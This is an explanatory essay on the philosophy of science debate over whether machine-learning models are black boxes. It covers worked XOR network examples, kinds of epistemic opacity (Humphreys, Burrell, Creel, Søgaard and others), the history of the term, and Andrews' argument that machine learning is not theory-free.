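# Are machine-learning models really black boxes? The opacity claim and its critics in the philosophy of science

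## What people mean when they call a model a black box

In science and engineering, a black box is a system that people study through its inputs and outputs, without reference to its inner workings. In discussions of artificial intelligence, the phrase usually refers to machine learning, in which a program learns its settings from examples instead of getting them from a programmer, and especially to deep learning, which uses large artificial neural networks. Journalists, engineers and philosophers often describe these networks as black boxes by nature, meaning that they work but nobody can say how. Critics, including the philosopher of science Mel Andrews, reply that this is exaggerated and confuses a gap in present knowledge with a property of the models.

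The two sides agree on many of the facts. In *Interpreting opacity*, the philosopher McNeill (2022) notes that we know everything that goes on within a neural network, that we usually know the data behind it, and that its designers know how they built it, yet leading designers still call their systems opaque. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) conclude that it is inappropriate to call networks black boxes, because people designed and built them. Examining the parts of a network helps show how somebody can know everything that goes on in it and still find it opaque.

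### A network small enough to read

A neural network is a long formula made of many small, similar pieces called units. Each unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common function is ReLU ("rectified linear unit"), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Some units take the network's input directly, and others take the outputs of earlier units. The units between the input and the final output are called hidden units. The architecture is the plan of which units feed into which. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, which stay fixed when somebody uses the network. The numbers that the units produce for a particular input are the network's activations, so these change from input to input.

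A network that computes exclusive or (XOR) takes two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A formula without hidden units cannot do this. *XOR Problem & ReLU Networks* (Ma, 2025) explains that, with the four possible inputs as the corners of a square, the two that need the answer 1 are diagonally opposite, so no single straight line separates them from the other two. The arithmetic also rules it out, because for any formula a·x1 + b·x2 + c, the outputs at (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same sum as the outputs at (0, 1) and (1, 0), but XOR needs those sums to be 0 and 2.

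Two hidden units are enough:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The units' roles are easy to describe. The value of h1 is the number of inputs that are on. The value of h2 is zero unless both are on, so it detects that case. The output is the count, minus two when both inputs are on. A university course text, *Breaking Through*, gives the general principle that hidden units transform the input into new coordinates, in which a hard problem becomes an easy one. Here the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) both map to the point h1 = 1, h2 = 0, which a straight line can now separate from the other two points.

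A person can choose numbers like these by hand for a toy network, but in anything larger they are found by training. Training requires examples with known right answers and a loss function, which is a formula that turns the gap between the network's output and the right answer into a single number. Suppose the weight on h2 were −1.5 instead of −2, with everything else as above. The input (1, 1) would then give 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, where the right answer is 0. If the loss is the square of the error, it is 0.25. By calculus, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight is 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1. The slope is positive, so lowering the weight a little will lower the loss. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves to −1.6, the output falls to 0.4 and the loss falls to 0.16. After enough repetitions, the weight settles close to −2. Training a large network repeats this step for every parameter at once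 over a huge number of examples, using a method called backpropagation to compute all the slopes efficiently.

Anyone who has the network can read its architecture, its loss function and every parameter, and can record every activation for any input. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, therefore distinguish training from the trained model, which is the fixed set of numbers and operations that training leaves behind. The training procedure is not mysterious, and students in a first course often have to program it. In Duede and Davey's view, the opacity belongs to the trained model.

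The training step above shows why. Training moved the weight on h2 to the right value, and at no point did the idea "both inputs are on" enter the calculation. Training produces numbers that work, without a label on any of them. Nor does the behaviour of a network settle what its units do. Here is a second network for the same task:

k1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

k2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y = k1 + k2

The second network gives the same four answers, but it has no count and no detector for "both". One unit responds to "the first without the second" and the other to "the second without the first". Testing the two networks on the four inputs would not reveal the difference. It would appear only on an unusual input such as (0.5, 0.5), for which the first network gives 1 and the second gives 0. One practical reason to care about a network's internal mechanism is that it determines what happens in cases nobody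 has tested.

With two units, a reader can work out the roles from the formulas. This is much harder in a large network, partly because of its size. Running a network with a billion parameters, small for a language model today, takes roughly a billion multiplications for each word or word fragment. A person doing one multiplication a second without sleep would need more than thirty years. The greater obstacle is that the units have no obvious roles. In the small network, h1 and h2 drew only on the inputs x1 and x2, whose meanings were already known. In a deep network, most units draw on hundreds or thousands of other units whose roles are also unknown. The weights are also hard to interpret. If both weights into h1 are multiplied by 0.37 and the weight out of it is divided by 0.37, the network gives the same output for every input, but h1 is no longer recognisably a count, and training does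 not favour the version that people find easier to read.

### Four claims in one phrase

Somebody who calls a model a black box may be making any of four claims, and often makes several at once without saying so:

- the access claim: nobody outside the organisation that owns the model can look inside it;
- the survey claim: nobody can go through all the steps of its computation;
- the meaning claim: nobody knows what its internal quantities stand for;
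- the world claim: the model gives no understanding of the part of the world that it predicts.

These meanings of "black box" are easy to confuse because they all seem to apply to a large commercial language model. Simpler cases show that each can apply where others don't.

The access claim would be true of the two-unit network if a company put it behind a paid web service, because customers would see only its inputs and outputs. If the service accepted only 0 and 1 as inputs, they could not find out which of the two XOR networks they were using. The company's engineers would still understand it completely. Users of much ordinary software also cannot see how it works, even though its developers can. As an essay in the magazine Eurozine on the history of incomprehensible software points out, people can view the code of open-source programs but generally not that of commercial ones, and machine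 learning makes no difference to this.

The standard example for the survey claim is the proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours suffice to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1977 by reducing the problem to a check on 1,834 graphs, which took a supercomputer more than a month of continuous running. No human can check the proof step by step. Yet Duede and Davey argue that the program was transparent in the way that matters, because it did what Appel and Haken would have done, only faster and without tiring. They knew exactly what the program was for at every point, and could in principle have said which graph the computer was working on and how far the check had got.

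Duede and Davey then imagine a neural network for the same job. A mathematician trains it on graphs already known to be four-colourable or not, finds that it never makes a mistake on new examples, and runs it on the 1,834 graphs. After about a minute, it classifies all of them as four-colourable. The mathematician could still say which graph the network was processing, but not how it reached its verdict on that graph. The old program and the imagined network are both too long to follow by hand, so the survey claim is true of both, but only the network has units whose roles nobody can state.

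In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, published a good test of whether the meaning claim can be true of a model short enough to follow. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of very small trained networks that anybody can download. One of them has 432 parameters. It takes in ten numbers, one after another, and gives the position of the second largest, correctly 95.3 per cent of the time. Its parameters would fit on a sheet of paper, and a single run takes fewer than 3,000 multiplications, which would take a few days with a pocket calculator. Nothing about the network is secret, and it has few enough steps to survey, but ARC put substantial effort into it and still did not fully understand it. The researchers worked out approximate roles for five of its sixteen hidden units. One of the five, for instance, holds the largest number so far, leaving out the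 most recent. Most of the other eleven have too many strong connections to be analysed in the same way.

How much this shows depends on what counts as understanding, and ARC's standard is demanding. An explanation must let someone work out the network's accuracy by reasoning from its parameters, rather than simply running it on samples, and the reasoning must not rely on more unexplained coincidences than training can account for. ARC met this standard with a ten-parameter network that picks out the smaller of two numbers. From the parameters alone, the researchers derived an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate they measured. The largest network that they believe they "more-or-less fully understand" has 32 parameters. By a looser standard, the partial account of the 432-parameter network would count as some understanding, since ARC does know something about what its units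 do. Still, the example shows that size and secrecy do not explain all of a model's opacity.

The remaining claim, the world claim, can hold even for a model that is entirely clear as mathematics, because the model may still not help us understand the thing it predicts. Many staircases have a lamp with one switch at the top and one at the bottom, and flipping either switch turns the lamp on or off. With the right choice of which position of each switch to call 1, the lamp is on when exactly one switch is at 1. The two-unit network predicts this lamp perfectly, and we understand the network perfectly, but we learn nothing from it about the wiring. The wall contains no counter and no detector for "both", and the second XOR network would have predicted the lamp just as well.

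Philosophers disagree about whether the reverse can happen, so that a model nobody can read still helps people understand something. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart tries to resolve the disagreement between those who deny that deep networks provide any understanding of real-world phenomena and those who have recently argued that they can. In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner address the worry that neuroscientists who model the brain with neural networks are trading one black box for another. They accept that the networks are difficult to understand but deny that this must hinder understanding of the brain. If they are right, the meaning claim can be true of a model even when the world claim is false.

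Guest and colleagues write that we know the structure of neural networks, what they are for, and which function they are supposed to approximate. This is true, at least for anyone who has the model. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe an information-processing system: its task, the procedure that accomplishes the task, and the physical or mathematical parts that carry out the procedure. A network's builders know the task, because they chose it, and they know the parts. But they did not choose the procedure, which helps explain how they can seem to know everything about the network and still not understand it. The two XOR networks, for example, have the same task and the same kind of parts but follow different procedures. The meaning claim is about the procedure, so knowing the task and the parts does not refute it.

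### Three sources of opacity

Opacity can also be classified by its causes. In the influential article *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three. First, companies and institutions keep their systems secret to protect themselves from competitors or from people who would game the system. Second, most people lack the technical training to read code or mathematics, even when they are allowed to see it. Third, the mathematics of machine learning operates on very many quantities at once, which does not match the way people reason.

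These causes can overlap. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* describes how Malioutov, a research scientist at IBM, built a machine-learning system for a large insurance corporation but could not explain it to the client, because the client's staff had no training in the field. The article adds that training might not have helped them, since the model was a neural network.

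These kinds of opacity have different remedies. Publication or an audit addresses secrecy, and education or a patient expert addresses the lack of training. None of these does much for the mismatch that Burrell lists third, as ARC's published 432-parameter network shows. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, whose definition many later authors use, treats opacity as relative to a person at a particular time, so the same model can be opaque to the insurance client and much less so to its builder.

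Burrell's causes only partly match the four claims. Secrecy makes the access claim true. The mathematical character of large models gives rise to both the survey claim and the meaning claim, which is one reason people conflate them. The world claim falls outside her scheme because it concerns the relation between a model and its subject matter. A person with full access and excellent training could still face this problem.

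### From radar sets to neural networks

The idea of describing a device only by its inputs and outputs is older than the name "black box". In the 1920s, theorists of electric circuits began to describe a section of circuit by the equations that hold at its terminals, regardless of the wiring between them. The name became popular during the Second World War. The historian Peter Galison traces this to the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where radar engineers housed amplifiers, receivers and filters in black-speckled enclosures. Also at MIT in those years, the mathematician Norbert Wiener designed a predictor for anti-aircraft guns that treated the enemy pilot similarly, estimating his next move from the statistics of his previous moves.

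Wiener went on to found cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things, where the black box became a topic of its own. The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby gave it a chapter in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He imagined an experimenter who presses the buttons of a sealed device of unknown origin, writes down what happens, and looks for regularities. The written record contains everything that can be learned this way. The method is limited because, as Claude Shannon had shown, indefinitely many different internal structures can produce any given external behaviour of an electrical network. The two XOR networks are a small example. The philosopher Mario Bunge set out a formal theory of black boxes in 1963 and defined the approach as one for which the contents of the box are irrelevant.

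For these writers, "black box" mostly described a way of treating a system. An engineer treats an amplifier as a black box because its insides do not matter for the job, and can open it if they start to matter. Software testers still use the phrase in this sense. In the philosophy of science, too, it could refer to a temporary state. Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024), in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, recall that Hanson described scientific theories as passing through three stages: a black box whose internals are opaque, a grey box with some discernible structure, and finally a glass box. Ashby went further and used the term in a sense that does not set computers apart from other objects. He held that all real objects are black boxes, since nobody ever knows the whole of any mechanism, and thought this true even of a bicycle, whose interatomic forces the rider never observes.

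Complaints that computers had become incomprehensible began long before deep learning, as the Eurozine essay documents, and people had written most of the programs in question line by line. Wiener wrote in 1960 that people could perhaps understand any machine eventually, but that their understanding might come long after it was useful. In 1964 the novelist Stanisław Lem predicted devices whose structure nobody would understand. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky observed in 1967 that when several programmers work on one large program, none of them may understand all of it. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum devoted a chapter of *Computer Power and Human Reason* to "incomprehensible programs". He later gave the example of a simulation of the world economy with about ten thousand lines of code, around a fifth of the length of an average iPhone app in 2013.

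The essay starts with a remark by Chris Volinsky, whose team competed for the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve film recommendations. In 2008 the New York Times reported him as admitting that his team's program had become a black box. He later stood by the quotation and explained that the final solution combined more than 800 models. By 2016 the press was reporting that people had only recently stopped being able to understand algorithms.

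Trained networks do differ from earlier software. Some earlier systems could explain their reasoning rather well. Mattioli and colleagues cite MYCIN, an early program that applied explicit rules to help doctors select antimicrobial drugs and could answer their questions about its reasoning. Somebody once had a purpose in mind for each line of a large hand-written program, even if that person has since left and the documentation is missing, whereas nobody ever had such a purpose for a particular weight in a trained network.

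At some point "black box" stopped referring to a decision about how to study a system, or a stage in getting to know it, and came to describe the system itself. The older usage leaves open whether somebody will look inside, whereas people who use the phrase in the newer sense tend to assume that looking inside is no use. For the access claim that assumption is plainly wrong, since an owner can publish a model tomorrow. A billion multiplications are obviously too many to follow by hand, but the meaning claim and the world claim are harder to judge. For each of the four claims, the question is whether it is true of today's trained networks and, if so, whether it is true by the nature of such networks or only for now.

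## Opacity in practice and opacity in principle

Most philosophers who try to separate what nobody knows yet from what nobody could know start from a pair of definitions by Humphreys. They were not originally about machine learning. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, was replying to two other philosophers, Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who had argued that computer simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. A computer simulation calculates, step by step, how a model of something such as the climate changes over time. Humphreys thought that simulations did raise a new problem, because scientists had come to depend on calculations that no person could go through. He defined two kinds of opacity:

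- A process is *epistemically opaque* to an agent X at a time t if, at that time, X does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements, and only then.
- It is *essentially epistemically opaque* to X if X's own nature rules out knowing them all, and only then.

Roughly, an element is epistemically relevant if it matters for knowing whether and why to accept the result. Humphreys says only that the relevant elements depend on the kind of process. In a mathematical proof, for example, one reader may count a step as part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to matter.

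Plain opacity can change over time. A proof may be opaque to a student on Monday and clear to her by Friday. Essential opacity does not depend on time and would disappear only for a different kind of agent. This distinction is close to the one between practical opacity, which more work, better methods or better access could remove, and principled opacity, which no work or method could remove for beings like us.

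However, the word "all" makes the definition of essential opacity easy to meet. A process with a billion relevant elements is essentially opaque to a person who can look up any one of them but cannot know them all. Humphreys accepted this consequence and held that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque. His definition therefore leaves open how much people can understand about such a process.

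### Understanding a simulation that nobody can check by hand

The answer depends partly on how finely one divides the process. Beisbart (2021) points out in *Opacity thought through* that if the elements of a simulation are large, such as the state of the modelled system on a particular date, they are clearly relevant, but a scientist can read them off the output. If they are single additions and multiplications, there are far too many for anyone to know, but it is doubtful that all of them are relevant.

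Durán and Formanek, whose proposal Beisbart discusses, avoid the difficulty by calling a simulation opaque when nobody can survey all the steps that justify its result. Nobody can check the whole of a large simulation by hand, however it is divided up. Beisbart replies that modellers have long known this and that their standard response is to run the program on problems with known answers. He also thinks the definition leaves out much of what people mean by opacity.

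His main example is HadCM3, a climate model from the British Met Office. In one application, it predicted that the average sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. That result could be explained at any of three levels. A physical explanation would describe currents in the computer's circuits. A computational explanation would list the arithmetic. An explanation at the level of the modelled climate would give the starting state and the equations for the atmosphere and the ocean, which the program couples once per simulated day, and would include the claim that the program solves those equations well enough.

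Nobody can know the physical or the computational explanation. HadCM3 advances in thirty-minute steps, so a simulation of four centuries has about seven million steps, each involving a great deal of arithmetic. But Beisbart thinks that scientists can know the explanation in terms of the modelled climate without too much difficulty. They know the starting state and the equations, and although it is hard to verify that the program solves the equations correctly, they can often make a good case that it does. So the simulation is essentially opaque as arithmetic, but people can still know why it gave its answer. A process may be understandable even if nobody can survey it step by step. Stuart and Nersessian describe a similar combination in systems biology, where models are opaque but have still had explanatory success.

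Beisbart sets a high standard for this understanding. Following the philosopher Alison Hills, he distinguishes knowing why something happened from understanding why, which includes being able to say what would have happened if things had been slightly different. For HadCM3, that would mean working out how the 0.44 metres would change under a different treatment of clouds, or which change to the starting conditions would give 0.32 metres instead. Scientists generally cannot do this without running the model again, and each run is slow. On one processor, a low-resolution version took about four hours to simulate a month, so at that rate the 110 years to 2100 would take about 220 days. People who have watched many runs learn to anticipate some of the results, but mostly qualitatively, for instance that rainfall goes up when a certain parameter does.

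For this reason Beisbart still counts the simulation as opaque, although he defines opacity as a matter of degree. On his definition, a method is opaque to the extent that average scientists find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* also argues that opacity comes in degrees, but stays closer to Humphreys' definition. The climate model shows that partial understanding is possible without surveying the steps, but not that full understanding is.

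Even a complete survey does not guarantee understanding. Beisbart imagines a super-scientist called Susan who knows every relevant detail of a simulation's calculations and has checked them all. She knows that a certain variable was above 1 at one step and above 0.8 at the step before. She may still not realise that it was above 1 *because* it had been above 0.8, and she may be unable to say what would have followed from a mistake in one calculation. Similarly, ARC's researchers could follow every operation in their 432-parameter network but could not say what most of the hidden units did.

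HadCM3 is easier to understand than its arithmetic because its programmers wrote it in terms of oceans and air. A trained network usually has no such description. Buijsman and Durán (2024) note in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* that, outside neuroscience, machine-learning models contain no explicit representations of the physical quantities involved. Researchers would have to discover any level of description at which people could understand such a network.

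### Opaque in which respect, and to whom

Several philosophers have proposed finer distinctions than Humphreys'. Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) distinguishes transparency of the algorithm, of the code that implements it, and of a particular run on particular hardware and data. A person can have one without the others. Somebody who understands the formulas of the two-unit XOR network may never have seen the code, and somebody who has read the code may not know that a faulty memory chip spoiled a particular run. Creel accepts that some complex systems cannot be made fully transparent, but she does not conclude that scientists should treat them as mere instruments. Scientists can still aim for the form of transparency most useful for the task. If they suspect that a surprising result comes from the equipment, for example, they need to know about the run.

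With a trained network, "the algorithm" can mean either the well-known training procedure or the procedure that the trained model follows, which may be unknown. In 2022 the philosopher Florian Boge drew a related distinction between how-opacity, which concerns how a network changes its function in response to data, and what-opacity, which concerns what it has learned. Boge argues that what-opacity does not reduce to how-opacity. The XOR example supports this, since following the training of h2 step by step would not reveal what h2 detects. Andrews disputes his further claim that what-opacity is unique to deep networks. The slides *Against epistemic transparency in algorithmic science* quote Boge as assuming that opacity is relative to an agent and as allowing that how-opacity may concern all three of Creel's forms.

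In an earlier paper on particle physics, *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, Boge and Grünke compare the simulations that physicists use to model particle collisions with the deep networks that they use to pick out interesting collisions. They trace the opacity of the simulations to complexity, since each one combines a vast range of models from different branches of physics. They trace the opacity of the networks to the method itself, because a network adjusts its own weights during training. They call both kinds of opacity contingent and argue that physicists can overcome them to some extent. They also argue that there is a fundamental kind, which they define for agents in general, but in their view all these kinds are continuous with opacity in science done without computers.

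Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, looks for the properties of a network that are enough to make it opaque. He calls a network inference-opaque when human experts cannot say, upon inspection, why in general it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque when they cannot say how in general its parameters resulted from its training data. A doctor's reasons for a diagnosis can differ in a similar way, because she may point to a patch on the scan or say that past patients with the same symptoms had cancer. Søgaard considers five properties that people have blamed for opacity:

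- size, since networks have overwhelmingly many parameters;
- continuity, since they work with continuous quantities instead of yes-or-no values;
- nonlinearity, since their output is not a simple weighted sum of their inputs;
- instrumentality, since their parameters have no defined meaning;
- incrementality, since training goes through small batches of examples in a particular order.

He tests each of these properties by adding it to a simple model that everybody can understand. If the model becomes opaque, the property is a source of opacity. One of his simple models is a decision tree, a set of nested if-then rules, that outputs 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes and 0 for red boxes and blue cylinders. This is the exclusive-or problem with colours and shapes. The tree is nonlinear, but anybody can follow it, so nonlinearity alone does not make a model opaque. He adds that the ReLU function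 works much like a simple tax system, with nothing to pay below a threshold. A naive Bayes classifier adds up the evidence from separate clues according to how often each clue occurs in each class. It uses continuous values but is easy to understand when it is small, so continuity alone does not make a model opaque either.

Size can make a model inference-opaque without making it training-opaque. A small classifier of film reviews might label a review positive because eight positive words outweigh four negative ones. In longer reviews, there are too many relevant words for anyone to keep in mind, so the classifier becomes inference-opaque. It is still not training-opaque, because one can calculate any single parameter by counting words in the training data. This method does not work for deep networks. Søgaard notes that two networks with different random starting values, trained on the same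 data in the same order, will be influenced by different examples. He concludes that each kind of opacity stems from only one of the five properties. Incrementality is the likely source of training-opacity, because the order of the examples makes no difference to his simple models.

The argument about size is less convincing as an explanation of what makes networks special. In a film-review classifier with a billion parameters, each parameter still has a known meaning, such as how common a word is in positive reviews. The survey claim is true of that classifier and the meaning claim is false, but Søgaard's definition of inference-opacity covers both claims. ARC's network suggests that the difference between them matters. Its 432 parameters are more than anybody can hold in mind, so size may be part of the problem. But a naive Bayes classifier with 432 parameters would probably have given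 ARC little trouble, because its builders would have known what each parameter meant.

*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl 2026) is the most detailed treatment of opacity in training. Stein and Raidl distinguish prediction opacity, ignorance of the real-world patterns that a trained model encodes, from learning opacity, a lack of understanding of how the weights change during training. One poorly understood phenomenon they cite is "grokking", in which a network begins to do well on new examples long after it has mastered the ones it trained on. Engineers can record every weight at every step of training, so learning opacity is not a result of secrecy.

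Stein and Raidl find three properties that training shares with the complex systems natural scientists study. First, small differences in the starting weights can lead to very different results. For the XOR task, the starting weights could determine whether training ends at the network that counts its inputs or the one that does not. Second, training involves feedback, because each adjustment depends on the weights that earlier adjustments produced. Third, the course of training is sensitive to the training data. Removing these properties would fundamentally alter how networks learn, so Stein and Raidl suggest that some sources of opacity may be irreducible.

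This is a reason to doubt that anyone will be able to predict in detail where a training run will end, but a much weaker reason to doubt that people can understand the resulting model. We understand both XOR networks without knowing anything about their starting weights. The huge film-review classifier is the opposite case, since its training is easy to explain but its classifications are not. Stein and Raidl expect progress on learning opacity to help with prediction opacity, and it may, but solving either problem does not require fully solving the other.

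### What would have to change?

One way to tell practical from principled opacity is to ask what people would need to overcome it. The opacity is practical if they need more time, a better method or better access, and principled if they would need a different kind of mind. The answer often depends on what they want to know about the process.

Multiplying two numbers of a million digits each by the method taught in school takes a trillion single-digit multiplications. At one a second, a person would need more than thirty thousand years. If every step counts as relevant, the calculation is essentially opaque to any individual, and only a vastly longer life and a vastly larger memory would change that. A million people sharing the work could finish it in under twelve days, but each would know only a millionth of the steps.

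This opacity is principled, but it hardly matters, because every step is of the same familiar kind and we can easily say how different numbers would have changed the product. If one of the two numbers had been larger by one, the product would have been larger by exactly the other number. By Beisbart's standard, we understand the multiplication better than scientists understand HadCM3, even though nobody can survey either.

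No method will let a person know every arithmetical step of the climate model. But faster computers would allow more runs to answer what-if questions, and better mathematics might make those runs unnecessary. Humphreys says that if researchers found analytic solutions (exact formulas) to a simulation's equations, the opacity of the relation between the model and its application would disappear. The formulas would not help anybody follow the old computation, but its steps would no longer be relevant because people would not need it. Even essential opacity can therefore disappear without any change in human nature, if scientists find another route to the same result.

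Scientists can also make a climate model more opaque by replacing the physically based calculations in one part of it with a neural network. Buijsman and Durán discuss one such network, which was highly accurate on test data but could not handle sea-surface temperatures more than 4 kelvin higher than those in its training data. The philosopher Kawamleh, whom they cite, attributes this failure to the network not representing the physical processes involved. The added opacity is opacity in practice, because the researchers could remove it by going back to the physically based calculations, though these take more computing time.

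People can be opaque too. An experienced radiologist may recognise a tumour reliably without being able to explain how. *Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024) would call this "knowledge how", the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's term, which it contrasts with knowledge that comes with a rationale. According to the article, deep networks produce knowledge how but, because they are opaque, do not generally produce knowledge with a rationale. The radiologist's judgement is opaque to her colleagues and to herself, and more introspection might not help. But her colleagues could alter the scans to see which changes affect her verdict, and neuroscientists may learn more about how the brain recognises patterns. Since better methods and better access could reduce the opacity, it seems to be at least partly opacity in practice.

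Schoeman (2025) argues in *Epistemic opacity* that people struggle to understand modern networks much as they struggle to understand brains, and that opacity may be an emergent feature of any such complex system. Even if it is, that does not make networks opaque in principle. Networks are also much easier to study than brains, because a researcher can record every activation and repeat the same input as often as she likes.

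Practical opacity can still last long enough to cause trouble. A June 2026 post on the academic blog Crooked Timber uses the term "Humphreys opacity" for cases where the person who has to make a decision can't survey the steps of a process in time. Neither users nor engineers can survey a large language model's steps in real time. The post adds that a running copy of a language model also seems to lack insight into its own machinery, like the radiologist. The post leaves open whether the obstacle is physical or a matter of cost, but either way, an explanation that takes a year to find doesn't help a patient who needs an operation tomorrow.

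The most difficult case is a network whose features match no human concept. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, reports that Humphreys came to describe deep networks as having "representational opacity". People build the hardware and choose the architecture, but the computer constructs the details of the internal representations. In Ratti's example from psychiatry, researchers used to choose which features of a brain image a model would use, such as cortical thickness. When a network constructs its own features, psychiatrists may be unable to tell whether they correspond to anything recognised in psychiatry.

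A feature of a machine-learning model that matches no present human concept may match one that people could acquire, in which case its opacity is practical. In his 2009 article, Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. Weinberg says that the computer would produce a mountain of tape, and asks how anyone would recognise properties such as turbulence, entropy and temperature in it. Physicists had to invent the concept of entropy, which students now learn from textbooks. A feature would be opaque in principle if it had no short description, so that the only accurate account of it was a list of numbers too long for anyone to take in.

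We can't tell from the definitions which of these is true of the features in real networks. Philosophers have offered general arguments on the question, but they can also consult the growing research on the internals of networks. For example, *Clarifying the Opacity of Neural Networks* (Raleigh and Knoks 2025) cites more than a dozen such studies alongside the philosophical literature.

The table applies the test to the main kinds of opacity.

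| Kind of opacity | Relative to the agent? | Practical or principled? |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity (some relevant element unknown) | Yes, and to the time | Can be either |
| Essential opacity | Yes, to the agent's nature | Principled for the full list of elements, though another route to the result may make the list irrelevant |
| Opacity of algorithm, code or run | Yes | Often practical for the form that a task requires |
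| How-opacity, training-opacity and learning opacity | Yes | Partly practical; foretelling the exact course of training may be impossible in principle |
| What-opacity | Yes | Practical if people could learn the concepts, principled if no short description exists |
| Inference-opacity | Yes, to human experts | Principled for holding every parameter in mind, undecided for what the parameters do |
| Difficulty of understanding why an outcome arose | Yes, to average scientists | Mostly practical, and a matter of degree |
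| Fundamental opacity | No, it concerns agents in general | Principled |

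## Andrews' case against the claim that machine learning is a thing apart

In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) argues that every scientific use of machine learning depends on theory, and that scientists who try to do without theory do worse science. Andrews rejects the view, held by some philosophers, that deep networks are opaque because of how scientists build them. On that view, a network starts only from data, whereas a climate model starts from ideas about oceans and air, so there is no reason to expect familiar ideas inside the network. Andrews posted the first version in October 2023 as *The Devil in the Data* and has revised it at least twice.

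Andrews uses "theory" broadly, to cover theories in the textbook sense, knowledge of the subject, and any prior way of dividing the subject into concepts. A doctor who decides that a patient's age is worth recording is already using theory in Andrews' sense.

### What the distinctness claim says

The distinctness claim is that machine learning differs in epistemic kind from earlier scientific modelling because it learns from data without theory. Andrews finds versions of this claim in many places. A 2019 report from the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute said the standard way to use machine learning in science is to search a large data set for hidden patterns "without taking into account anything about where the data came from". A scientist surveyed by Chubb, Cowling and Reed said that researchers used to start with a hypothesis and collect data to test it, but now the data determine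 which hypothesis they can find.

Such hopes are older than deep learning. Andrews points out that in 1985 the biologists Richard Levins and Richard Lewontin described researchers who expected correlation analysis to let them learn from data without theory. The methods were regression and principal component analysis, which are now standard statistics.

Several philosophers have defended the distinctness claim in more careful terms. Srećković, Berber and Filipović contrast traditional statistical models, which represent causes that researchers have already proposed, with machine-learning models, which they call "theory-agnostic". Boge writes that a computer simulation begins with a conceptualisation of its target, but deep learning begins with a conceptualisation of data. Mieke Boon says that nobody needs to supply the machine-learning process with a theory, mechanism or law.

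These philosophers disagree about what follows from the distinctness claim. Boge and Srećković's group expect machine learning to change science profoundly because it offers predictions without explanations, while Boon concludes that it cannot replace science because science needs concepts. The 2023 abstract of *The Devil in the Data* therefore separates the distinctness claim from what it calls the disruption claim, the prediction that machine learning will radically change the kind of knowledge science produces. Refuting the distinctness claim would remove one reason for the prediction, though there could be others.

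### Why learning from data takes more than data

Andrews' main argument is short:

- Induction, which means drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones, needs background assumptions as well as data.
- Machine learning is a form of induction.
- So no inference by machine learning is free of theory.
- The distinctness claim says that machine learning is different because it is free of theory.
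- So the distinctness claim is false.

The claim about induction goes back to David Hume. Past sunrises alone don't guarantee that the sun will rise tomorrow. We also have to assume that the future will resemble the past in the relevant way. Computer scientists accept this too. In an interview with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), the machine-learning researcher Tom Mitchell makes the same point about concluding that all swans are white after seeing only some of them. Andrews adds that we need a concept even to count several experiences as instances of the same phenomenon.

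The philosopher John Norton takes this further in his material theory of induction. He argues that an induction is good because of facts about its particular subject, not because it follows a general rule of the form "these As were B, so all As are B". A chemist can learn the melting point of pure copper from one careful measurement, but a doctor who measures one person's height learns very little about the next person's. The two inferences have the same form, but we accept the one about copper because we already know that samples of the same pure metal melt at the same temperature.

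The no free lunch theorems, which the computer scientist David Wolpert published in the 1990s, are mathematical results related to Hume's point. The two-input networks described earlier can illustrate them. There are four possible inputs, and the right answer for each could be 0 or 1, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible tasks. Suppose a learner sees that (0, 0) gives 0 and that (0, 1) and (1, 0) each give 1. Only two of the sixteen tasks fit these examples. "Exclusive or" gives 0 for the remaining input, (1, 1), and ordinary "or" gives 1. If both tasks are equally likely, every learning method has the same one-in-two chance of getting (1, 1) right as a coin toss.

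More examples don't change this. Suppose a clinic asks each patient ten yes-or-no questions. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers, each with a correct diagnosis of "ill" or "well". A learner that has seen the diagnosis for 1,000 of them still has 24 to predict. There are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, ways to fill in the missing diagnoses, all consistent with what the learner has seen. If a method gets 20 of the 24 right for one way of filling them in, it gets 4 right when every missing diagnosis is reversed, so every method averages 12 right across all the possibilities.

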